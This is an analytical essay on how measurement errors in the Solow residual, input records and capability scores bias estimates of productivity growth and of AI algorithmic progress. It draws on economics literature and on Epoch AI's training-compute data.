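A headcount makes the Solow residual too high when the average worker is becoming more productive, because it understates the growth of labour, and too low when new workers are less productive than existing ones. Weighting workers by pay can correct for this, but the correction can be too large. If a degree raises pay by more than it raises output, perhaps because employers use it to identify people who were already able, the weighting attributes too much growth to education.

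### Changes in how hard firms use their capital

Jorgenson and Griliches adjusted only for the long-run trend in the use of capital, so their residual still rose and fell with the economy. Denison calculated that their fully corrected residual grew by 0.01% a year from 1950 to 1961 and by 2.01% a year from 1961 to 1965. Part of this increase probably came from firms putting idle machines and underused staff back to work, since technology is unlikely to have stood still for eleven years and then leapt ahead.

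The effect on a single year's residual can be large. Suppose firms go from using 80% of their machines to using 90%, while the number of machines stays the same. Capital in use grows by ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, but recorded capital does not grow. With a weight of 0.36 on capital, the residual for that year is about 4 percentage points too high, which is more than the economy's usual growth rate. If use then falls back to 80%, the residual is too low by the same amount. The errors cancel over a full business cycle, which is why economists prefer to measure from one peak to the next.

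Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball published a more careful correction in 2006. Nobody records how hard people work or how intensively firms run their machines, but there are records of hours per worker. They reasoned that a firm that needs more output quickly will lengthen the working week, ask for more effort and run its equipment harder at the same time, so changes in hours can stand in for changes in the other two. They estimated this relationship for separate industries and removed the effect of changing effort and machine use, along with the effects of market power and returns to scale.

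The uncorrected residual rises in booms, which made better technology look like their cause. In the corrected series, when technology improved, output changed little at first, and firms used less labour and invested less. Output rose strongly only after several years. The method depends on hours and effort moving together. If a firm shortened the working week but made people work harder, the correction would have the wrong sign.

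### East Asian growth

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew so fast from the 1960s that many observers credited them with exceptional productivity gains. In a 1995 paper, *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Alwyn Young measured how much their inputs had grown. In Singapore, the share of the population in work rose from 27% to 51% between 1966 and 1990, which alone added about 2.6% a year to the number of workers per head. Investment had also risen sharply as a share of output, and workers were much better educated. After Young subtracted the contribution of these inputs, the residual was 2.3% a year in Hong Kong and only 0.2% in Singapore, where output had grown by 8.7% a year. With inputs measured this way, the productivity gains were unremarkable compared with those of other countries.

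The low figure for Singapore depends on the country's investment records, though, and Chang-Tai Hsieh questioned them in 2002. Because all income from production goes either to workers or to the owners of capital, he could also calculate the residual from the weighted growth of real wages and the real rent on capital. If Singapore had accumulated capital as fast as its accounts recorded, with almost no gain in productivity, the return on capital should have fallen, but Hsieh found that it had stayed about constant. His estimate of productivity growth in Singapore was more than 2 percentage points a year higher than the conventional one, while the two methods gave similar answers for Hong Kong and South Korea. One explanation is that Singapore's accounts overstated investment, which would make a residual based on them too low.

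### Investment that the accounts miss

Firms often have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and build up data before they benefit from a new technology, and the accounts treat most of this work as an ordinary cost rather than an investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this biases the Solow residual. During the reorganisation, the accounts include the staff who do the work but not the value of what they build, so the residual is too low. Later, this unrecorded capital raises the firm's output, and the residual is too high. The error dips and then rises over time, which gives the curve its name.

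The timing of the switch depends on how fast the hidden investment and the hidden stock of capital are growing. If the accounts in effect enter zero for both growth rates, then roughly

**error in the residual = (hidden capital's share of income × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)**

In an invented example, hidden investment is 5% of output and grows by 40% a year, so the accounts miss 2.0 points of output growth. Hidden capital earns 4% of income and grows by 20% a year, so they also miss 0.8 points of input growth. The residual is therefore 1.2 points too low. Some years later, hidden investment is still 5% of output but grows by only 5% a year, while the hidden capital earns 8% of income and grows by 12%. The accounts now miss 0.25 points of output growth and 0.96 points of input growth, so the residual is about 0.7 points too high, even though they have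 missed the same kinds of spending throughout.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to investment linked to computer hardware and software. They estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. Their estimate relies on the stock market to value what the accounts leave out, so investors' mistakes would affect it.

Some of the capital that makes AI productive may also go unmeasured. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* that firms need to build up new ways of organising work before AI becomes fully productive, and that nobody measures this properly. They add that cloud computing also hides capital. A firm that rents AI by subscription is recorded as buying a service, although it uses someone else's software and machines much as it would use its own.

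An AI laboratory could have its own J-curve. Engineers who spend a year building tools and training environments count towards that year's research effort, but the benefit may come in later models. When it does, an analyst could easily mistake it for the effect of AI assistance.

### Price indices for computers

A new computer often costs about as much as the one it replaces but does far more, so statisticians have to decide how much of the spending to count as extra quantity. People usually worry that statisticians allow too little for better quality. The Boskin commission concluded in 1996 that the official US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, about half of it because of unmeasured improvements in quality. Overstating inflation makes measured output growth, and so the residual, too low.

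Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, finds an error in the opposite direction. He looked at US industries that use computer and electronic components to make other products. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices should fall and its customers should buy more. Young estimated how strongly prices and sales respond to productivity in general, and found that industries that use many electronic components don't follow the same pattern. The simplest explanation he found is that the statistics overstate these industries' productivity gains by about 0.3 points a year for each percentage point of costs that goes on these components.

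That adds up to about an eighth of measured US output growth between 2000 and 2021, and half of productivity growth. Even before Young's adjustment, measured productivity growth had slowed from 0.84% a year in 1987–2004 to 0.32% in 2004–2021. After the adjustment, industries that use more electronic components no longer show faster productivity growth than others.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that a gain in productivity has the same effect on prices and sales whatever its source. The other is that the use of electronic components affects prices and sales only through productivity. Young tried every combination of supply and demand responses in a wide range, and none removed the discrepancy. He also cites direct evidence that price indices can fall too fast, from a study that found they did so by 6% a year for desktop computers and 8% a year for notebooks between 2011 and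 2020.

The error changes sign as goods move along the supply chain. Suppose electronic components make up 10% of a machine builder's costs. By Young's estimate, the statistics overstate the growth of its output by 3 points a year, which makes its productivity growth look too high. If a factory spends 20% of its costs on these machines, its measured input growth is then 0.6 points too high and its measured productivity growth is 0.6 points too low. Young tested for this pattern separately and found that productivity growth was higher in industries that used more of the components and lower in industries whose suppliers used more of them.

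Errors in an AI capability index could bias attribution in either direction. If scores rise faster than real ability, perhaps because developers train their models on material that resembles the tests, analysts will overestimate algorithmic progress. But if they use the same scores to measure how much AI labour goes into research, they will also overestimate the growth of that input and attribute less of the progress to other causes.

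### Counterparts in AI data

The table matches the corrections with similar problems in the records of AI development.

| What economists corrected | Residual before the correction | When the bias reverses | Counterpart in AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of labour | Too high | New workers are less productive than existing ones | Counting all researchers as equal |
| Use of capital | Too high when use is rising | Use is falling | Chips owned, as opposed to chips running |
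| Prices of investment goods | Too high | Investment's share of output exceeds capital's share of income, or the error is new | Converting spending on chips into computing power |
| Growth of inputs in East Asia | Too high | Records overstate investment | Very fast growth in staff and compute |
| Hidden investment | Too low at first | The investment starts to pay off | Internal tools, data and training environments |
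| Quality of computers | Too high, on Young's evidence | Price indices miss quality, or the industry buys overstated inputs | Test scores that rise faster than ability |

The comparison with economics has limits, most of which make the AI problem harder. Young could compare many industries, as could Basu, Fernald and Kimball, which let them separate general patterns from the peculiarities of one industry. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. Bontadini and colleagues point out that these companies make most of the world's investment in such models, so aggregate figures mainly describe them and may reveal little about other firms. With so few companies, errors are also less likely to average out, and one laboratory's decision to publish more or less about its computing power can shift the whole series.

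The AI data series are also short. Jorgenson and Griliches had twenty years of data, and moving the start date by three years still changed their residual from 0.10 to 0.74. Many company records on AI staff and compute begin around the end of 2022. Four years is too short to average over several rounds of hiring and chip purchases, or to see the results of hidden investment.

The lack of a market price for capability may be the hardest problem to get around. National accountants start with money that changed hands and split it into a price and a quantity. They also know that payments to workers and owners must add up to the value of output, which allowed Hsieh to check the figures for Singapore by a separate route. Customers pay for access to an AI model, but nobody buys a unit of capability. Bontadini and colleagues have built an experimental quality-adjusted price index for AI services,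 but the adjustment requires a measure of how much more capable the models have become. Any error in that measure would carry over into the index, so the index can't be used to check the measure independently.

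## What random error in the inputs does to a regression

Random errors in compute records do little harm when the analyst has fixed the weights in advance and is averaging over many models, because the figures that are too high mostly cancel those that are too low. The errors don't cancel in a regression, which estimates the effect of compute by comparing models with different recorded compute. There, they make compute look less useful than it is. The part of compute's contribution that the regression misses then appears as an effect of time, which analysts interpret as better algorithms.

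Classical measurement error is random error that is unrelated to the true value and to anything else that affects the outcome. When a regression has a single input and the records of it contain classical error, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) calls it the "Iron Law of Econometrics" and traces its history to the 1870s. When capability is regressed on compute, attenuation happens because the models with the highest recorded compute include many whose figures are too high. Their capability reflects their true compute, which is lower, so the fitted line is too low at that end. The line is too high at the other end, which makes the slope too flat.

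### The derivation

Suppose the earlier regression equation is correct, with T for training compute and t for the release date in years:

capability = k + b·ln T + c·t + e

As before, c/b is the rate of algorithmic progress, with b in index points per log unit of compute and c in points per year. The last term, e, is everything else. Compute also grows over time:

ln T = constant + d·t + s

In this equation d is the log growth rate of compute, and s is the distance of a model's compute above or below the trend for its date. The analyst doesn't see ln T, only ln T + m, where m is classical error. The reliability ratio is the share of the recorded variation around the trend that is real:

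**R = variance of s ÷ (variance of s + variance of m)**

To separate the effect of compute from that of time, the regression in effect relies on whether models with unusually high compute for their date are also unusually capable for their date. The recorded excess in compute is s + m, where s is the real excess and m is measurement error, but only s affects capability. The estimated compute effect is therefore bR, where b is the true effect and R is the share of the variation in recorded excess that is real.

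Capability really rises by c + bd points a year, c from algorithms and bd from growing compute. Random errors don't change this total, or the recorded growth rate of compute, because they average out at every date. The fitted equation has to match the total, so when it attributes only bRd points a year to compute, it attributes the remaining c + bd(1−R) to time.

Dividing the time effect by the compute effect gives the estimate of algorithmic progress:

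**estimated progress = [c + bd(1−R)] ÷ bR = (c/b + d)/R − d**

This exceeds the true rate, c/b, by **(c/b + d)(1−R)/R**.

The true growth rate of effective compute is c/b + d. Because the regression underestimates how many points compute adds, it overestimates how much compute each point is worth, and the estimated growth rate of effective compute is 1/R times the true rate. The analyst then subtracts the correct growth rate of training compute and attributes the rest to algorithms.

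The regression attributes some of compute's effect to time because release dates are accurate and later models tend to have more compute. When a compute figure is unreliable, the release date helps predict the model's true compute beyond what the figure shows.

*Teacher bias or measurement error?* (van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) shows that the same algebra applies to Dutch schools. Teachers recommend a secondary-school track for each child at about age twelve, and children from richer families get higher recommendations than poorer children with the same test scores. In data on about 148,000 pupils, measurement error, rather than teacher bias, explained 35 to 43% of this gap. Test scores are a noisy measure of ability, and children from richer families score higher on average, so the regression attributes some of the effect of ability to family income. In a regression of AI progress,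 compute corresponds to ability and the release date to family income.

### A constructed example

Suppose algorithms really improve 3x a year and training compute grows 4.5x a year, so c/b is 1.10 and d is 1.50. The table uses constructed numbers in which each log unit of compute adds 6.5 index points.

| Reliability ratio | Compute effect (points per log unit) | Time effect (points per year) | Estimated algorithmic progress |
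|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0× |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 4.0× |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8× |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 9.2× |

The index rises by 16.9 points a year in every row. With accurate records, the regression attributes 9.8 of those points to compute. At a reliability of 0.8, it attributes only 7.8 to compute and the other two to time. The estimated log rate is the time effect divided by the compute effect, so overstating the first and understating the second raises it from 1.10 to 1.75.

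A larger sample wouldn't correct the bias. With thousands of models, the confidence interval would narrow around 5.8x. If algorithms hadn't improved at all, the same records would still show progress of about 1.5x a year, and with enough data that false result would be statistically significant.

The bias is also larger when compute grows faster. If training compute had been flat, a reliability of 0.8 would have turned 3x into 3.9x.

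Published estimates of algorithmic progress are just as sensitive to the compute effect, whether it varies because of measurement error or for some other reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts algorithmic progress at about 4x a year using the compute effect from Meta's Llama 2 models, and at 20x a year using the smaller effect from Llama 3.1.

### What the reliability ratio depends on

Moderate recording errors can lower reliability to 0.8. Suppose the typical model's compute is a factor of 2.7 (one log unit) above or below the trend for its date. Typical recording errors of 1.4x then give a reliability of 0.9, errors of 1.65x give 0.8, and errors of 1.9x give 0.7. Outsiders estimating the compute used in an undisclosed training run could easily be wrong by that much.

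The reliability ratio also depends on which models are in the sample. If an analyst keeps only the leading models of each period, their compute may vary half as much around the trend. With the same 1.4x errors, reliability would then fall from 0.9 to 0.69 and the estimate would rise from 4.0x to 9.5x, even though the compute figures are just as accurate.

Measuring reliability without removing the time trend overstates how reliable the records are. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) gives the general rule that when a regression contains other variables, only the variation they leave unexplained counts as signal. Suppose models are released evenly over five years, with compute growing 4.5x a year, one log unit of scatter and errors of 1.65x. Most of the variation in recorded compute comes from the trend, so comparing true and recorded figures gives a reliability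 of 0.96. An analyst who put 0.96 into the formula would expect the regression to show 3.4x. With the trend removed, reliability is only 0.8, and the regression would show 5.8x.

### Worse disclosure can look like an acceleration

Suppose an analyst fits the regression separately to two periods. In the first, laboratories publish most of their compute figures, and the reliability is 0.9. In the second, they publish few, outsiders fill the gaps with rough estimates, and the reliability falls to 0.7. Algorithms improve 3x a year in both periods, but the estimated rate rises from 4.0x to 9.2x, an increase of about 60% in the log rate.

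A check on total compute wouldn't catch this, because the noisier figures are still right on average. The false acceleration also lasts longer than one caused by a fall in coverage, because the estimate stays too high as long as the records stay noisy. If laboratories began publishing again, progress would appear to slow.

### Filled-in values

When a model has no compute figure, the analyst may fill in a typical value, such as the average for similar models. The true values then scatter around the recorded one, and the error is unrelated to the recorded value. This is called Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. It differs from classical error, in which recorded values scatter around the true one.

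Berkson error causes no attenuation in a linear regression. If the true compute of the models recorded at 10²⁵ operations averages out to that figure on a log scale, their average capability is right for 10²⁵ operations, and the fitted line goes through the correct point. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon example in which researchers assigned the area average to people who had no reading of their own. The estimate is less precise, however, because the averages hide real differences between individuals.

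Pulling compute figures towards an average that ignores release date can still leave the time effect biased. Suppose an analyst knows that extreme compute figures are often mistakes, and pulls every figure towards the average of the whole sample. The right amount of pulling removes the attenuation in a regression on compute alone. But it raises the figures for early models and lowers those for late ones, so recorded compute grows too slowly, and a regression that includes time still attributes some of the effect of compute to time. Van Huizen and colleagues found that pulling test scores towards the average likewise leaves the bias in the family-income effect exactly as large as before.

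In the five-year example, pulling the figures towards the overall average would lower the estimate only from 5.8x to 5.3x. Pulling each figure towards the average for its own release date, so that it keeps 80% of its distance from that average, would bring the estimate back to 3x. To do this, the analyst would need to know the reliability.

### Errors that follow capability or the calendar

An analyst might instead infer missing compute from benchmark results, on the grounds that a strong model must have had a large training run. This requires an assumption about how good the algorithms were. If the analyst assumes that algorithms haven't improved, the inferred compute accounts for all the growth in capability, and the regression finds no algorithmic progress. Assuming algorithmic progress of 3x a year would likewise produce an estimate of 3x a year. A sample that mixes inferred and recorded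 compute will tend to give an estimate between the assumed rate and the rate implied by the recorded data.

Less extreme versions of this problem can push the bias either way. If people tend to overestimate the compute of models that do surprisingly well, the estimated effect of compute includes some of that unexplained performance. This offsets attenuation, and outweighs it if the covariance between the compute error and the unexplained part of capability, e, is larger than b times the variance of the error. Estimated algorithmic progress is then too low. A similar bias can arise even with accurate records, because laboratories with better algorithms may choose to use more or less compute. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) analyzes this problem.

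Adding more models from a given year doesn't average out an error they all share. If every model's recorded compute is too low by an amount that grows steadily over time, comparisons between models of the same date are still correct, and so is the estimated effect of compute. But recorded compute grows too slowly, and estimated algorithmic progress rises by exactly the shortfall in compute growth, as it does in growth accounting.

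Shared errors that fluctuate from year to year bias the estimated effect of compute toward zero when the regression uses a linear time trend. Giving each year its own intercept avoids this, but the errors then distort the measured progress between years, as a change in coverage does.

### Two noisy inputs

In a regression of algorithmic progress on staff and research compute, both inputs may contain errors. Laboratories with more staff also tend to have more research compute, so errors in one input affect the coefficient on the other.

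The next table also uses made-up numbers. The true weights are 0.55 on staff and 0.45 on research compute, and the two inputs vary equally around their trends, with a correlation of 0.8. The first two columns give the variance of each input's error as a share of that input's true variance around its trend.

| Error in staff | Error in research compute | Estimated weight on staff | Estimated weight on research compute |
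|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

When staff records are accurate and compute records are noisy, staff appear to matter four times as much as research compute, even though the true weights are close. Staff also get too much weight when both records contain errors, provided the compute records are worse. If both are equally noisy, both weights are too low. An analyst who knows only that the records are noisy can't tell whether a given weight is too high or too low.

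Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, separates two effects. One, which he calls weight shifting, moves credit from a noisy input to the variables that vary with it. The other shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion, but it disappears if even one variable in the regression is free of error. Release dates are usually accurate, so only weight shifting remains in a regression that includes them. Weight shifting can still lower the total weight on the noisy inputs. When the errors in staff and research compute are both 0.5, their weights add up to 0.78 instead of 1. If both inputs triple each year, the missing 0.22 moves 0.24 log units of yearly progress into the time trend, nearly as much as the 0.27 credited to AI assistance in the earlier accounting example.

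Weight shifting can also give credit to a variable that has no effect. In a widely used theory of corporate finance, a firm's investment depends on the ratio of its market value to the cost of replacing its capital, and cash flow should have no additional effect. Studies keep finding that cash flow matters. Abel attributes this to measurement error in the ratio, combined with a correlation between cash flow and the ratio's true value.

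Error in measured compute could also make AI assistance appear to contribute to progress when it doesn't. Suppose an analyst adds a measure of how much each laboratory uses AI in its research, and that AI use has no effect on progress but has a correlation of 0.8 with research compute. With both variables in standard-deviation units and a true weight of 0.45 on research compute, leaving out compute gives AI use a false weight of 0.36. Including a noisy record of compute, with an error variance of 0.5, only reduces the false weight to 0.21. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) argues more generally that adding a noisy control often does little to remove this kind of bias. An analyst who has "controlled for compute" may therefore still be attributing much of compute's effect to AI.

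### Following the same laboratories over time

Some laboratories may have consistently better researchers or data than others, which can distort comparisons between them. A common remedy is to follow each laboratory over several years and relate changes in its output to changes in its inputs. This removes the effect of any differences between laboratories that stay constant over time.

Unfortunately, much of the real variation in the inputs drops out as well. A laboratory with unusually high research compute this year will probably have unusually high research compute next year, so the difference between the two years removes most of the signal. Independent recording errors don't cancel. They add up, because each difference contains two of them. If ρ is the correlation between the true deviations from trend in one year and the next, the reliability of one-year changes is

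**variance of s × (1−ρ) ÷ [variance of s × (1−ρ) + variance of m]**

With ρ at 0.9, records with a reliability of 0.9 in levels have a reliability of only 0.47 in one-year changes. If the correlation falls by the same factor each year, the reliability of three-year changes is higher, at 0.71. In the constructed example of capability and training compute, a reliability of 0.47 would raise the estimate of algorithmic progress from 3x a year to an absurd 54x.

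In the classic treatment, *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (1986), Griliches and Hausman studied how employment varied with output at 1,242 US manufacturing firms between 1972 and 1977. Theory suggested that 1% more output should go with at least 1% more employment. Comparing firms of all sizes gave 0.97%. Comparing each firm with its own average over the six years gave 0.64%, one-year changes gave 0.48%, and changes over the full five years gave 0.73%. Measurement error theory predicts this order. Bad records were only part of the "error" here, since firms hire for the output they expect, and actual output fluctuates around it.

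Random error can't explain everything in their results. Under the simplest assumptions, a true effect of 1% and no relevant lasting differences between firms, the error variance would have to be 0.038. One-year changes contain twice the error variance, so their variance should be at least 0.076, but it was only about 0.025.

Differencing can also help if the errors last longer than the real deviations. Griliches and Hausman give the example of a capital stock in which equipment is assumed to last twenty years. A mistake in one year's investment then stays in the stock for twenty years, so the errors in neighbouring years have a correlation of about 0.95, and taking one-year changes removes most of the error. If the errors for the laboratories above were that persistent, the reliability of one-year changes would rise from 0.47 to 0.95.

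Which case applies to AI depends on how people compile the records. An outsider who overestimates the number of chips a lab owns this year will probably do so again next year, and differencing removes much of that error. Estimates made from scratch each year are more likely to have independent errors, in which case differencing makes the attenuation worse.

### Noise in the capability score

Benchmark scores contain random errors too, but these don't bias the result if they are unrelated to compute and release date. They raise some models' scores and lower others' at every level of compute, so the average score at each level is still right. In the equation they add to e. As Hausman explains, they make the estimates less precise but don't increase any attenuation caused by noise in compute.

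The loss of precision can still matter, because algorithmic progress is a ratio with the compute effect in the denominator. In the constructed example, the true figure is 3x a year. Estimating the compute effect 20% too high by chance would give 1.9x, and estimating it 20% too low would give 5.8x, which is a much larger error.

People who build an index may smooth uncertain scores by pulling them towards a typical value, which reduces noise but also removes real differences between models. *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001) shows that when recorded values are best guesses of this kind, errors in the input cause no bias and errors in the outcome pull the estimated effect towards zero, which is the reverse of the usual rule.

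For example, *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) regresses economic growth, as measured in the US national accounts, on stock and bond prices. The first official growth figures vary less than the revised ones because statisticians have to fill in missing data with trends. The coefficients were larger with the later figures, which use more complete data.

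How much the smoothing biases the estimate of algorithmic progress depends on what it pulls scores towards. If it shrinks all differences between scores by 20%, the time effect and the compute effect both fall by 20%, and their ratio stays the same. If it pulls each score 20% of the way towards the average for its release date, the trend over time stays the same but the differences between models released on the same date shrink. The compute effect then falls by 20%, the time effect rises to compensate, and the estimate goes from 3x a year to 5.8x, the same as when the compute records had a reliability of 0.8.

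Noise in the score also causes bias when the score is used as an input, for example when an analyst uses models' capability to measure how much AI labour goes into research. The regression then understates the effect of AI labour and may attribute the difference to staff or research compute. Jerzak and Jessee show that the estimate shrinks less when the analyst has rescaled the score to a fixed spread, because the rescaling offsets part of the shrinkage. The estimated effect is then the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.8 leaves 89% of the true effect instead of 80%.

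## Training compute and the estimates of algorithmic progress

Many AI companies don't publish the training compute of their models, so most estimates of algorithmic progress use figures outsiders have worked out. The largest public collection, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, is the institute's database of more than 3,700 models. Its compilers enter the developer's figure where there is one and otherwise estimate the compute.

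### How outsiders estimate training compute

The compilers prefer to count operations, as Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database's methods, explains. For a typical language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains once on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. An outsider who knows only the total number of parameters has to guess how many are used.

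If a developer hasn't disclosed the model's size or data, the compilers can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved. OpenAI said that training the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. The compilers assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of 30%. The resulting estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

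Utilisation in large runs is usually between 30% and 50%, so a guess of 40% can't be far off for any one model, but it could still bias a trend. If true utilisation rose from 30% to 50% over five years while the compilers kept assuming 40%, they would understate the log growth rate of compute by 0.10 a year, and measured algorithmic progress would be too high by the same amount. The compilers reduce this risk by choosing a utilisation typical of the model's period. The number format can matter more. For MedBERT, a medical model trained on one chip for a week, not knowing the format leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate.

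When there is too little information for either method, the compilers may estimate compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then read off how much compute a new model's scores would normally require. For leading models from 2024, they fitted the curves only to models whose algorithms were about as efficient as those of Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficient. Using these figures to estimate algorithmic progress would be circular, as explained earlier. Epoch AI's guide warns against using them to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, and users can filter them out.

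### The size of the errors

Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label, which corresponds to a 90% interval. The table converts these intervals into typical errors (one standard deviation, assuming a bell curve on a log scale). The last column gives the reliability ratio if all the errors were classical and models' true compute typically differed from the trend by one log unit.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical error | Reliability |
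|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 1.95× | 0.69 |
| Likely | within 10× | 4.1× | 0.34 |
| Speculative | within 31× | 8.1× | 0.19 |

Even the best label, "Confident", would correspond to a reliability of about 0.7. In the earlier constructed example, a reliability that low turned progress of 3x a year into 9.2x. This probably overstates the bias. "Confident" also covers figures that developers published themselves, which should be accurate to well within a factor of 3. Each label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more accurate than its label suggests. And if the compilers make sensible best guesses, much of the error is Berkson error, which causes no attenuation.

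"Speculative" records include important models. The estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

Disclosure has since worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they publish, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late. Cunningham and colleagues also describe compute data for models since 2024 as scarce and uncertain. A regression that covers both older and recent models therefore has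 noisier compute figures for the recent ones, which is where people look for an acceleration.

The growth rate of compute is known more precisely than any one model's compute, since independent errors average out. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If effective compute grew 15x a year, that interval alone would put algorithmic progress anywhere from 2.5x to 3.75x a year. The interval doesn't cover kinds of compute that the records leave out.

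### Compute that the record leaves out

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, has become a major part of building reasoning models. Epoch AI's database has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, with fine-tuning defined as training an already trained model in a distinct phase. An analyst who uses only the main compute column may miss some or all of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Adding the two columns would help only if companies published the numbers, and in its essay on software progress, Epoch AI found too little public data to work out how fast reinforcement learning compute has grown.

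The same essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests. If that estimate counted only the compute used for initial training, and reinforcement learning used an equal amount, the true gain would be 5x. If reinforcement learning compute keeps growing faster than initial training compute, the recorded share of total compute will keep falling, which will add a false efficiency gain every year.

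Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and used 3% as much training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives an efficiency gain of about 33x. Including the teacher's compute brings the total to 103% of BERT's, which eliminates the gain. If ten students shared one teacher and each were assigned a tenth of its compute, the total per student would be 13%, a gain of nearly 8x.

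Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A company that already owns the teacher can make another small model for 3% of the cost. But an estimate of the compute needed to reach a new level of capability for the first time must include the teacher, because a student usually can't get there without one.

Generating synthetic data, meaning training text produced by another model, also takes compute that the record usually omits. By the operation counts above, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the generating model, and training on it takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If the generating model is ten times larger, each token takes 20 units of compute to generate and 6 to train on, so the record would include 6 of the 26 units, less than a quarter of the total. Training several models on the same text would reduce the generation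 compute per model, while discarding most of the generated text would increase it.

Each of these omissions makes algorithmic progress look too fast if it grows over time. At least one feature of the record may have the opposite effect. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. If developers have moved to less precise arithmetic and each operation now contributes slightly less to training, the record overstates the growth of useful compute.

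### The 2024 estimate of threefold progress

The widely used figure of 3x a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, they collected results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, using two standard collections of text. They measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token.

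Ho and colleagues fitted an equation with three parts, which Whitfill restates as

loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. The two q terms measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its data. If q_D doubles, a model does as well as it would have done with twice the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that both q terms grow at constant exponential rates, then used the two rates to calculate how fast the compute needed for a given loss fell. It halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year.

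The estimate covers only initial training and has a wide 95% interval, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5x to 64x after an update to the data. The regression used parameter count and dataset size as separate inputs, so errors in either could distort the estimate. But papers published in those years usually reported both figures, so bad records are a smaller worry here than for estimates from recent models.

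### When better algorithms influence the choice of compute

The equation gives every laboratory the same efficiency on a given date, but some have better algorithms than others. Laboratories may also decide how much data or compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. Whitfill shows that the regression then gives the wrong answer even if every record is exact.

If laboratories with unusually good algorithms also use unusually large datasets, the regression attributes the gains from both to data, because it includes dataset size but not algorithm quality. It therefore overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, the bias reverses.

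Whitfill thinks either could happen. A company with strong engineering may be good at both gathering data and designing algorithms. But a company already ahead because of its algorithms may see no need to pay for a huge dataset.

His formula fits the notation used earlier for attenuation, where c/b is the true rate of algorithmic progress, d is the growth rate of the input, and s is the recorded input's distance from its time trend. Let q be the distance of a model's algorithmic efficiency from its own trend, in log units. Then

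**error in estimated progress = −(c/b + d) × covariance(s, q) ÷ [variance(s) + covariance(s, q)]**

Whitfill's theorem is that the error and the covariance have opposite signs. It requires that the input has grown over time and improves performance, that algorithms have improved, and that the covariance is not so negative that the denominator is zero or negative.

Classical measurement error is a special case. If the record overstates a model's compute by m, the model looks as though it had m less algorithmic efficiency than it really has, so q = −m. The recorded distance from trend is now the real distance plus m. Its covariance with q is minus the variance of m, and the bottom of the fraction reduces to the variance of the real distance. The formula becomes

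error = (c/b + d) × variance of m ÷ variance of the real distance from trend

This equals the attenuation bias derived earlier, (c/b + d)(1−R)/R, and it is never negative.

When compute records are noisy and selection is also present, the covariances from the two problems add. If better algorithms tend to be used with more compute, selection lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress while noise raises it, and the two biases can cancel. Better records would then make the estimate less accurate, because they would remove the noise but not the selection.

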